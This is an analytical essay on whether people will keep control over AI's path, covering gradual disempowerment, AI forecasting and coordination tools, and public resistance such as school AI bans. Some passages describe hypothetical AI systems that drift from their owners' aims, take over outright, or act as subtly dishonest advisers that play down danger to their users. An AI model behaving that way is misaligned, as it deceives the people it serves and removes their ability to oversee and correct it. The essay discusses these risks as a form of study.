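A bank with healthy profits can afford to keep some human approval even if it costs more. Many firms, people and countries now pay extra for their values in this way. Assadi thinks this surplus may not last. Incomes are far above what people need to survive, but they can't grow forever on fixed resources, and a growing population could eventually bring them back down. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the present is a short interlude between two long periods of bare subsistence.

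Digital minds could end the interlude sooner. Drawing on Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, Assadi argues that AI systems which people can easily copy and modify would evolve quickly under uncontrolled competition. For example, one version of a lending system might refuse profitable loans that would probably ruin the borrower, while another grants them. Banks would run more copies of the version that earns more, and developers would build the next version from it, so the restraint would disappear even if no banker or developer had anything against it.

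Copying also makes competition between AI systems much faster than competition between societies. In the earlier example, the number of people who used a technology grew 1% a year faster than the rest of the population, and their share rose from 5% to 95% in about six centuries. If copies of one AI system multiply 1% a week faster than copies of another, the same change takes a little over eleven years.

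Assadi thinks such systems might come to focus better, enjoy their work more or fear failure more. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which they lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Hanson has applied similar reasoning to space, where settlers who use all their resources for further settlement might gradually outcompete the rest.

Selection takes time, though, and rapid technological change disrupts it. Assadi recalls the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war will be very different. In that case, the habits that won the last war have no time to spread. AI is now changing so fast that a trait that helps with this year's systems may be useless next year. The argument is therefore stronger for a distant future in which technology has stabilized than for the next decade. It also assumes that banks are free to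 run the harsher version. If the law required every lending system to refuse ruinous loans, no bank would lose business to competitors by refusing them.

### Evidence of adoption under pressure

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also mention Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Large firms are willing to replace people on this scale. But executives may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, and neither company seems to have automated against its wishes.

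The use of Chinese AI in the United States is closer to the pattern that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because officials objected to it. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They liked the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Airbnb uses such models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of them and thought that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.

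The committees compare this with American carriers' use of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to keep ignoring security whenever that lowers their initial costs.

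Huawei is the better example of firms disregarding a warning. The committees began investigating the Chinese models in April 2026, and three US security agencies issued a joint advisory in September, so some of the adoption came before these warnings. The companies may also have judged the risk sensibly. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data going to China.

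These cases don't show how much a company would have lost by refusing, and a firm that swaps an American model for a Chinese one hasn't necessarily handed over any more decisions. The government could also still act. It eventually got Huawei's equipment removed, and the committees now want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The cases are good evidence that firms will adopt a technology first and leave the wider risks to others, but weak evidence that nobody can stop them.

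### Whether owners keep control

The bank's shareholders benefit from automatic approval even if its loan officers don't. Davidson bases his main objection on this difference. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, competition between endless copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition doesn't force owners to give AI property either, because an owner can let AI systems make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

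Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, the path of technology could still be chosen, but by very few people.

Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital alone would need the state to keep enforcing theirs. Davidson answered that all property already depends on the state. But workers who lose their savings today can still earn a living, which would not be possible for people whose labour nobody wants. Kulveit also doubts that income in a person's name gives that person control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has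 very little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it.

Small failures of alignment could have a large effect over time. Suppose AI managers run almost everything for human owners, and each year 2% of what people control drifts towards purposes that no person would endorse. After 35 years people control only half of the economy. If the economy grows by 5% a year, that half is worth far more than the whole was at the start, so they may see no reason to complain. Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for that long. He expects people to set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment, and thinks these would probably either solve the problem or be so badly misaligned that an outright takeover would be the greater danger. He allows that slight misalignment might persist, however, and takes the argument most seriously in that case.

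### Whether well-aligned advisers would warn their users

If the managers of every bank had an honest and very capable AI adviser, they would know where automatic approval was leading. Davidson thinks presidents and the heads of AI companies with such advisers would likewise know that they were about to lose power, and would have strong reason to prevent it. He doesn't expect preventing it to be very hard, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and rivals who deal with one another repeatedly can punish cheating.

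The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model already know everything such an adviser could tell them, and they still over-automate. So a warning helps only if its recipients can also bind their rivals. Davidson's hope depends on AI making that easier and on enough of the right people listening. If half the leading powers let their advisers negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. Even willing parties have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, which may have no obvious solution.

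Kulveit's co-authors also replied that taking advice may be too slow. A committee needs days or weeks to consider what an AI recommends, and a rival that lets its AI decide could finish in seconds. Leaders might also understand a warning and go ahead regardless. Some might accept a lifetime of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Others might install a new system that has only a 90% chance of being aligned, because without it they would lose to a rival. A leader who took that gamble seven times would be more likely than not to end up with a misaligned system.

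Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt their systems for particular customers. People who profit from giving AI more freedom come to believe that doing so is right, and they prefer assistants that play down the danger. Those who want the truth can still buy honest systems, but everyone else dismisses their warnings as an attack. The scenario is a believable account of how people might fail to listen, but its AI is subtly dishonest and pursues its own aims, so it gives little support to the claim that people would lose control even to fully aligned systems.

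Davidson also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to let well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. The bank's borrowers might agree if the software turned out to be fairer than the officers. People would still be choosing that path if they understood what they were giving up and preferred it. The bank's case is harder to call a choice because its managers wanted to keep human approval but couldn't afford to.

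### Whether losing economic leverage means losing political control

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that politics can protect people from disempowerment because they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson similarly finds it hard to see how the people who run the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose their power if AI is aligned.

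Kulveit thinks this overestimates the power of presidents and chief executives, who often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He expects government AI to serve the institution too. If it served the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship, and other people in the state would fight it. Either way, most citizens would have less influence than now.

History only partly supports the link between economic and political power. Serfs and slaves did work that their societies couldn't do without, yet they had almost no say in government, so being useful to the economy is clearly not enough to give people political power. It may have mattered more that rulers came to need large armies of ordinary people. If so, automating combat threatens democracy more than automating loan approvals. A state with a rich source of income can also keep answering to its citizens.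 Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. But Norwegians have gone on working and paying taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

Kulveit's example of the British monarchy also counts partly against his argument. The king's formal powers did outlast his real ones, but earlier kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost the throne in the revolution of 1688. People who saw their influence declining might resist just as hard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says most gradual scenarios leave out this possibility.

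Davidson expects people to cope better because the process is slow, since they could study the problem as it appeared and use AI to deal with it. But strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and governments need soldiers. People would have to act while they were still needed, when most of them might be doing rather well out of AI.

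## The view that AI will make deliberate choice possible

AI could also help people use their influence while they still have it. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) argue that better foresight and coordination may let someone steer history deliberately for the first time. Douglas is also one of Kulveit's co-authors, and both arguments start from the worry that competition and other unplanned forces do most to shape the future. *The Choice Transition* adds that AI might bring those forces under control.

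### Forces that could not see ahead

Physics would mostly explain the world of ten billion years ago. Explaining the world of ten million years ago would require natural selection, and explaining that of ten thousand years ago would require the spread of ideas and customs. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight. Even human customs often spread without it. People copied what seemed to work, so they made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

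People have planned projects as large as the moon landings and the eradication of smallpox, but they are much worse at steering the world as a whole. The founders of the United States and the United Nations had some success, but their work also had important consequences they didn't expect. Markets can produce results that many of their own customers dislike. Millions of people like to eat meat, and their separate purchases have created factory farms that many of them find repugnant.

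Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "deliberate steering" for efforts to shape the large-scale future with enough foresight to anticipate which new forces will arise. They call the change that makes such steering the main force in history the "Choice Transition". It would take a long time, like the Industrial Revolution, and would require an actor or coalition that has a great deal of power, understands new forces early enough to shape them, cares about the distant future, and can carry out its decisions. Stone Age foragers who disliked farming, for example, met none of these conditions.

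The steering group would also have to control forces within itself. A council of states that could prevent an arms race, but not a struggle among its members, would soon lose its position. A group that managed both could block any successor it didn't approve of, so Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the change would probably be permanent.

A Choice Transition could happen under a liberal democracy with well-informed voters, or among many factions that still disagree but can avoid outcomes none of them wants. It doesn't require a single ruler or control over everything. But it could also happen under a dictator or an AI system, so a future may be deliberately steered without most people having any say.

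In a comment on the essay, Elias Schmied objects that it understates the difficulty. Most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition among the ideas of whoever is steering. Learning may also depend on trying variations and keeping what works, which would leave room for competition in any society that still wants to improve. This is a serious objection to the claim of permanence, but it has less force against steering one technology for a few decades. Governments have done that with CFCs since 1987 while leaving most other competition alone.

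### Six ways AI could matter

Suppose all ten banks in a country would like to keep human approval of loans, but each fears losing customers to the others if it does. AI might warn them in time that they were about to lose their experienced loan officers. AI assistants could also help the banks coordinate by working through far more possible agreements than their managers have time to discuss, and bringing back only the promising ones for approval.

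AI systems might also do some of the steering themselves. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect mixed cases, such as a government that leaves the planning to AI but reserves some judgements for people. It may be hard to say whether such a government is a group of people with better tools or a new kind of actor. Automation could also concentrate power, which would make steering easier because fewer parties would have to agree.

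The other two effects could work against human choice. AI may strengthen the forces that prevent deliberate steering, because a rival bank run by AI could expand overnight and would have no employees whose consciences might restrain it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would permanently rule out a Choice Transition, since the AI systems would probably work for owners who could understand the wider situation and make agreements. But that assumes the owners stay in control, which Kulveit doubts.

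Automated research could also make everything happen much faster. The world might move quickly from a state in which nobody can steer technology to one in which somebody steers it very effectively. Some actors could gain this ability while others were still bewildered by the changes around them, so deliberate steering could arrive sooner but leave most people out of it.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas don't try to estimate the net result of these six effects. Their best guess is that somebody will very likely gain this kind of control, though they accept that foresight and coordination may never catch up with a more complex world. They would like a broad coalition to gain control before any single actor can seize it. When they wrote, they thought this probably wasn't feasible yet but might become so, which is why they favour developing AI for foresight and coordination early. Their argument is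 persuasive about what AI could do, but less so about why the helpful effects would arrive before the harmful ones, since firms already have strong commercial reasons to build AI that competes.

It also offers little explanation of why powerful actors would start to care more about the distant future. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that those who do care have more reason to invest in shaping what later generations want, so their concerns may spread. That could take a long time, and accurate forecasts may not change people's priorities in the meantime. For example, a bank manager with a perfect forecast for 2040 may still focus on this year's bonus.

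### Three conditions that could hold competition back

Assadi asks what could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want. Without one, strong coordination among many states might do the same. If that fails too, a lasting advantage of defence over attack could let each society live as it likes without falling to its rivals. This last condition could stop competition from deciding the future without bringing about a Choice Transition, because nobody would be steering the world as a whole.

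No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers. AI could bring about a world government by making economic growth very uneven. Assadi says the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, so Britain outgrew the rest of the world by a factor of about 17. If a country that now has 15% outgrew the rest by the same factor, its share would rise to about 76%. Assadi imagines a rise to 95%, but the country would have to outgrow the rest by a factor of more than 100. Full automation might allow such growth, because output would no longer depend on the number of workers.

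Even a very rich country might not be able to conquer the rest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. Several countries might also automate at about the same time, leaving the balance of power much as it was.

AI could also help a world government last. AI systems needn't age or die, error correction could preserve the instructions they run on, and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. The same durability would make a global tyranny much harder to remove. A world government would need to be extraordinarily stable to settle the question for good. Assadi notes that a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left.

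AI could help states coordinate by making it easier to bargain, check each other's claims and bind themselves to promises, although it could also make them better at deceiving each other. Automation could make war less tempting by making everyone wealthier, provided that leaders' satisfaction grows roughly with the logarithm of wealth, *w*. Seizing an equally rich neighbour's wealth would then raise a leader's satisfaction by ln 2*w* − ln *w* = ln 2, whether both countries were poor or rich, but a leader who died in the attempt would lose a better life if the country was rich. Assadi warns that decision-makers may not always value wealth this way, since the pattern is a fact about present-day human psychology.

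People may also disagree less once they know more. One bank might want to keep loan officers because it thinks they are fairer than software, while another wants to drop them because it thinks they are more prejudiced. Both want fair loans, so good evidence about whether officers or software are fairer could lead them to agree. That evidence would not resolve the disagreement if the second bank wanted to drop loan officers because it wanted to lend faster.

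Assadi's example of a defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet cross the sea to reach them. AI could shift the balance towards either attack or defence. A system that finds flaws in software, for instance, helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. Outer space may eventually favour defence, because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, but that will take tens of billions of years.

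A society that is safe from invasion can still face economic competition. The ten banks could lose their customers to a foreign lender that approves loans in seconds. With strong defences, their government could keep the lender out without fear of conquest, but its citizens would have to accept slower and more expensive credit.

### A lower bound on the chance that competition decides

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula. Let *E* be an evolutionary future, *W* a world government, *M* strong multilateral coordination and *D* a strong defensive advantage. Then

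P(*E*) ≥ P(no *W*) × P(no *M* | no *W*) × P(no *D* | no *W* and no *M*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Assadi doesn't put numbers into the formula, so these are only for illustration. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that there will be no world government. If there is none, they give a 70% chance that strong coordination will also be missing, and if both are missing, an 80% chance that defence won't have a strong advantage. The bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, so this person should think there is at least a one in three chance that competition will decide the future.

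The result is a minimum because meeting a condition only makes choice possible. A world government with the power to ban a harmful practice might still decide not to. Someone who gives each condition the same chance of being met if the earlier ones fail would have to put that chance at 63% or more to bring the minimum below 5%. Being 95% sure of a single condition would also be enough. Assadi concludes that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident about at least one of the three.

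The formula assumes that competition is certain to decide the outcome if all three conditions fail. That assumption may be too strong. Foragers and farmers lived side by side in northern Europe for more than a thousand years without any of the three, and states might do well enough with weak coordination if the pressure on them is weak. If competition decides the outcome in only half of the cases in which all three conditions fail, the bound falls from 33.6% to 16.8%. The formula also leaves out the possibility that people die out or lose control to AI before competition decides the outcome. Assadi suggests adjusting for this separately, so a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would lower the original bound to 0.336 × 0.9, or about 30%.

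The steps also depend on one another. If states fail to form a world government because they distrust each other, they will probably also fail to coordinate. If that raises the second number from 0.7 to 0.9, the bound rises to 43.2%. But states may have no world government because they already cooperate well enough without one. If that lowers the second number to 0.5, the bound is 24%.

The formula does not account for whether people understand the consequences of their choices. In the original example, people have at most a 66.4% chance of being able to choose their future. If in half of those cases they could act together but would have to guess at the consequences, the chance that they end up with a future they meant to choose is at most about 33%.

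### Tools for bargaining and checking

In early 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a series of proposals for AI tools that could supply some of this missing coordination and knowledge. The overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, compares building advanced AI without such tools to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to find out whether there is air.

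Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI mediator that could interview 3 to 300 people separately. It would map where they agree and disagree, work out who is likely to have something new to add, and propose a decision. If people complained instead of approving the proposal, the system would try again. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible, and a 2024 system called the Habermas Machine already does something similar.

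In a harder negotiation, each party would have an AI delegate that learns that party's preferences. The delegates would communicate through a neutral mediator, a system that keeps each side's information confidential. One of the ten banks might disclose that it could afford human approval only for loans above £20,000, and another that it could afford approval for loans above £15,000. The mediator could then propose £20,000 to everyone without revealing which bank had given which figure.

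The banks might still lie to the mediator. A bank that could manage £15,000 has reason to say £30,000 if it expects the others to give way. Forethought acknowledges that, mathematically, no mediator can remove every incentive to lie without giving up some deals that would have been good for everyone. It hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile, or to make it hard to tell when lying would help. It also says nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, or reliably train a delegate to serve its client's real interests when flattery would please the client more.

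Once the banks had a deal, each would need to know whether the others were keeping it. They can't open their loan files to competitors, because the files contain customers' private details. An AI auditor could read everything, check how long officers spent on each application and how often they overruled the software, and report only whether the bank had complied. The auditor would then delete the bank's data from its computers. As in the repeated game described earlier, catching cheats sooner would make agreements possible between much less patient rivals.

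Forethought considers this tool the hardest to build. A bank could cheat by giving the auditor fabricated records, so the system would have to recognise when it was being deceived. Both sides would also need to trust the computer it ran on. Forethought suggests starting with lower-stakes uses, such as confirming that a supplier meets ethical standards without revealing who the supplier is.

Better coordination isn't always good for people outside the group. If all ten banks agreed to keep lending slow, borrowers might reasonably see them as a cartel. Forethought warns that AI companies could use the same tools to collude against the public, or that a small group could use them to plan a coup. It still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups.

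### Tools for looking ahead

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) also describes a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn this vague question into several measurable ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent news and return probabilities. It would also explain how those probabilities might miss what the person wanted to know.

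For decisions with many possible outcomes, a scenario planner could run hundreds of simulated futures. An AI would play each government or company, and another AI, the "game master", would judge what followed from their decisions. The user would learn which outcomes were common and which decisions changed the outcome.

Running more simulations reduces sampling error but doesn't improve the game master's judgement. If 30% of 400 runs end with the banks abandoning human approval, the margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points. But if the game master always underestimates how angry rejected borrowers will be, all 400 runs contain the same mistake. Forethought accepts that nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until 2030. It suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained on no data from after a chosen date. It also worries that people will trust such tools too much,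 and that those who can pay for the most computing will make the best forecasts and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### How well AI forecasts

AI is now about as good as professional forecasters at some kinds of question. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

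The summer round was even closer. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −0.26. A gap that small could easily be chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in another Metaculus contest on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

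Results from a separate benchmark are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. A critique, *The copier line*, examined questions where forecasters could see the current prediction market price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably did better. A system could therefore score well on these questions just by copying the price, which reflects what other forecasters already thought.

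The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI can forecast, but they cover only short periods. All the spring questions had answers by May, whereas the ten banks would need to predict lending over ten years. The strongest bots are also specialised systems. None of Metaculus's own bots, which were commercial models with a standard prompt, reached the top ten in the spring round. So good foresight may not yet be as widely available as Forethought would like.

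### Whether change will outrun foresight

Foresight has to improve faster than the world becomes harder to predict, and people's record of predicting AI progress is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on several tests. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. But their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

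Those forecasts were about test scores in a single year. Even an accurate one isn't enough to predict how AI will affect lending or politics, let alone ten years ahead.

Progress can also come abruptly. In the first four rounds of Metaculus's comparison, the bots showed no clear trend towards catching up with the professionals, but in the spring of 2026 they almost matched them. It is also unclear how much faster AI research will soon become. If AI automates much of that research, the past pace of progress will be a poor guide to the future pace.

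Faster research leaves less time to act on forecasts. Suppose forecasters can reliably predict the next two years of technical change at today's pace, and rivals need two years to negotiate an agreement. The forecasts give them just enough warning. If research becomes four times as fast, the same changes take only six months, so either the forecasts must cover four times as much change or the negotiators must finish in a quarter of the time.

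Forethought answers that the same AI could speed up forecasting. It could certainly read the evidence and draft agreements more quickly. But parliaments would still need time to debate, and forecasters would have to wait five years to learn whether a five-year prediction was right. They may get better at short-term questions long before anyone knows whether they can answer long-term ones.

Rivals can also make choices that need less foresight. The ten banks could agree to keep human approval for five years and then decide again, without having to predict the future of lending. The agreement would keep their officers in practice while the banks watched what happened in countries that had dropped the rule. The banks would lose something if automatic approval turned out to be better, and they would still have to enforce the agreement on one another.

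## The view that institutions and public reaction will decide

The ten banks' agreement to keep human approval for five years would work only if a regulator allowed it, customers put up with slower loans, and a court enforced it. Supporters of the fourth view expect laws, organisations and public opinion to matter in this way wherever people use AI, so they don't think AI itself will determine whether people choose their technologies. Some expect institutions to change slowly enough to leave people time to decide, while others expect the public to fight back.

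### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future. They don't mean that its effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

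Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it changes most people's lives. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use them, and industries slowly reorganise around them. A new model may appear within months, but a bank that wants to lend with it still has to test it, satisfy the regulator and teach its staff when to distrust it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the economic and social transformation to take decades. They also expected controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition will drive out that kind of oversight.

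AI has improved quickly since then, and the newer version of the argument allows for further rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced fast, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That finding may not hold for long, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

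Medicine is their main example of a bottleneck. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four to discover and six to test and approve. If AI cut discovery to a month, patients would still wait about six years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise determinists for ignoring the six years, and defenders of existing institutions for treating them as fixed. They would ask whether simulated testing and better regulation could shorten the trials. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also think societies should put much more effort into resilience, because highly capable models will probably remain widely available.

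This is a good argument against expecting technology to transform society by itself, but a bottleneck doesn't always reflect a choice. Governments decided to require drug trials, but incompatible hospital records, which nobody decided on, could slow AI just as much. Bottlenecks can also give way under pressure from rivals, as Swedish resistance to funding railways did during the Crimean War. Slow institutions give people time to act together, but some countries will have fewer bottlenecks than others, and the rest may feel they have to catch up.

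### The feedback that gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks public reaction could change the direction of technology as well as its speed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so people's losses never provoke a response that slows the process.

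Resistance could make the total loss of influence much smaller. In the earlier example, an initial 10% loss grew to 100% if each loss caused a further one *g* = 0.9 times as large. If each loss also provokes resistance that wins back a fraction *r* of it, the total is 10%/(1 − *g* + *r*), so with an *r* of 0.4 the decline stops at 20%. Nobody has measured *r* either, but Jedlička gives several reasons to expect it to be above zero.

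People act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether AI caused layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for them. A company that says AI caused layoffs it would have made anyway could still turn its former employees against the technology.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, but he thinks today's workers may be better placed to organise because many of those under threat are highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

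Mobilisation could entrench AI as well as restrain it, because some people would organise in its defence. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including employees and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or independence to AI. Some users may also grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that the systems restrict their freedom and rebel.

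Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of labour protection and may cope better with job losses, while China's government can control both deployment and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early decisions can last a long time. The British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped make the same width standard in the United States, where railways had used more than twenty different widths. Choices about whether to let anyone download an AI model might have similarly lasting effects.

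Such differences count against the idea that every society will lose control in the same way. But societies still compete, and a country that protects its workers might have to give up some of that protection if its rivals gain enough by automating. The differences could also make a joint agreement harder to reach, because governments with different institutions may want different things from it.

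Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They expect it to fail, partly because governments would have AI to watch and control their citizens. He acknowledges this, but thinks the transition is unlikely to happen without serious attempts at revolt. They therefore disagree mostly about whether resistance would work.

### A reaction that comes before the technology

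People could also react to AI that doesn't exist yet. Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI reaches human level or begins improving itself explosively, and usually expect society to change then or afterwards. Jedlička distinguishes this from a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation that such a point is near. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed law isn't enough.

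A social singularity could therefore come before the technological one and might prevent it. A forecast that AI will soon replace most workers could be self-defeating if enough people believed it and acted on it. It could also have no effect if those in power ignored it.

A warning can speed a technology up. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which told President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that German scientists might be working on it. The letter helped to start the American effort to build one, though Germany never mounted a sustained programme. The essay also criticizes politicians and executives for now speaking of AI as if it came from outside society and people could only adapt or put up guardrails. If leaders believe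 a technology is coming whatever they do, they have more reason to race for it and less to seek an agreement.

Jedlička doesn't offer a way to predict which of these reactions will win. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that the path is open than to the claim that people will choose it. A violent struggle could lead to an outcome that neither side wanted, and the path would then be neither inevitable nor chosen.

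### What the American public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. President Donald Trump had nevertheless argued against slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and 67% of respondents disapproved of how he was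 handling AI.

Calling something important in a poll is easy, and these answers don't show what people would give up for it. It is also unclear whom they would vote for. About 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks on the interstate day and night, and that he had no control over what happened. Widespread worry may have little effect if people feel that powerless.

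### Two school districts change course

Parents in New York had more success. In March 2026 the city's education department proposed rules that would have left most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the department put the plan on hold, and its chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city instead banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade for the coming school year, and limited high schools to a few approved ones. Hours later, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

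*A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that New York's ban covers about 600,000 children. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. Some educators object that bans could take away tools that help children who have special needs or are learning English.

Both districts have backed away from bans before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the next month, but by August 2023 New York had dropped its opposition and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo expects a similar retreat to meet more resistance this time, because parents and teachers have organised. The new rules may also be hard to enforce. Google's Gemini can appear when students search on school laptops, and Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, suggests that a district may be unable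 to switch off generative AI everywhere. The Los Angeles moratorium also doesn't apply to students' own phones.

These decisions are good evidence that public pressure can change how institutions use AI within months. But schools are under little competitive pressure. Few families would move to a neighbouring district because it allowed chatbots, so New York could refuse to allow them without losing many pupils. A bank, an army or an AI company that held back could lose much more.

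### Whether resistance works when institutions need people less

Researchers who worry about disempowerment can accept all this evidence but reply that strikes, votes and boycotts work only while institutions need people. If drivers like Theusch went on strike today, shops would soon run short of goods, but a strike would barely delay deliveries once most trucks drove themselves. In the formula above, *r* would fall as people lost influence. If *r* were only 0.1, the decline would stop at 50% instead of 20%.

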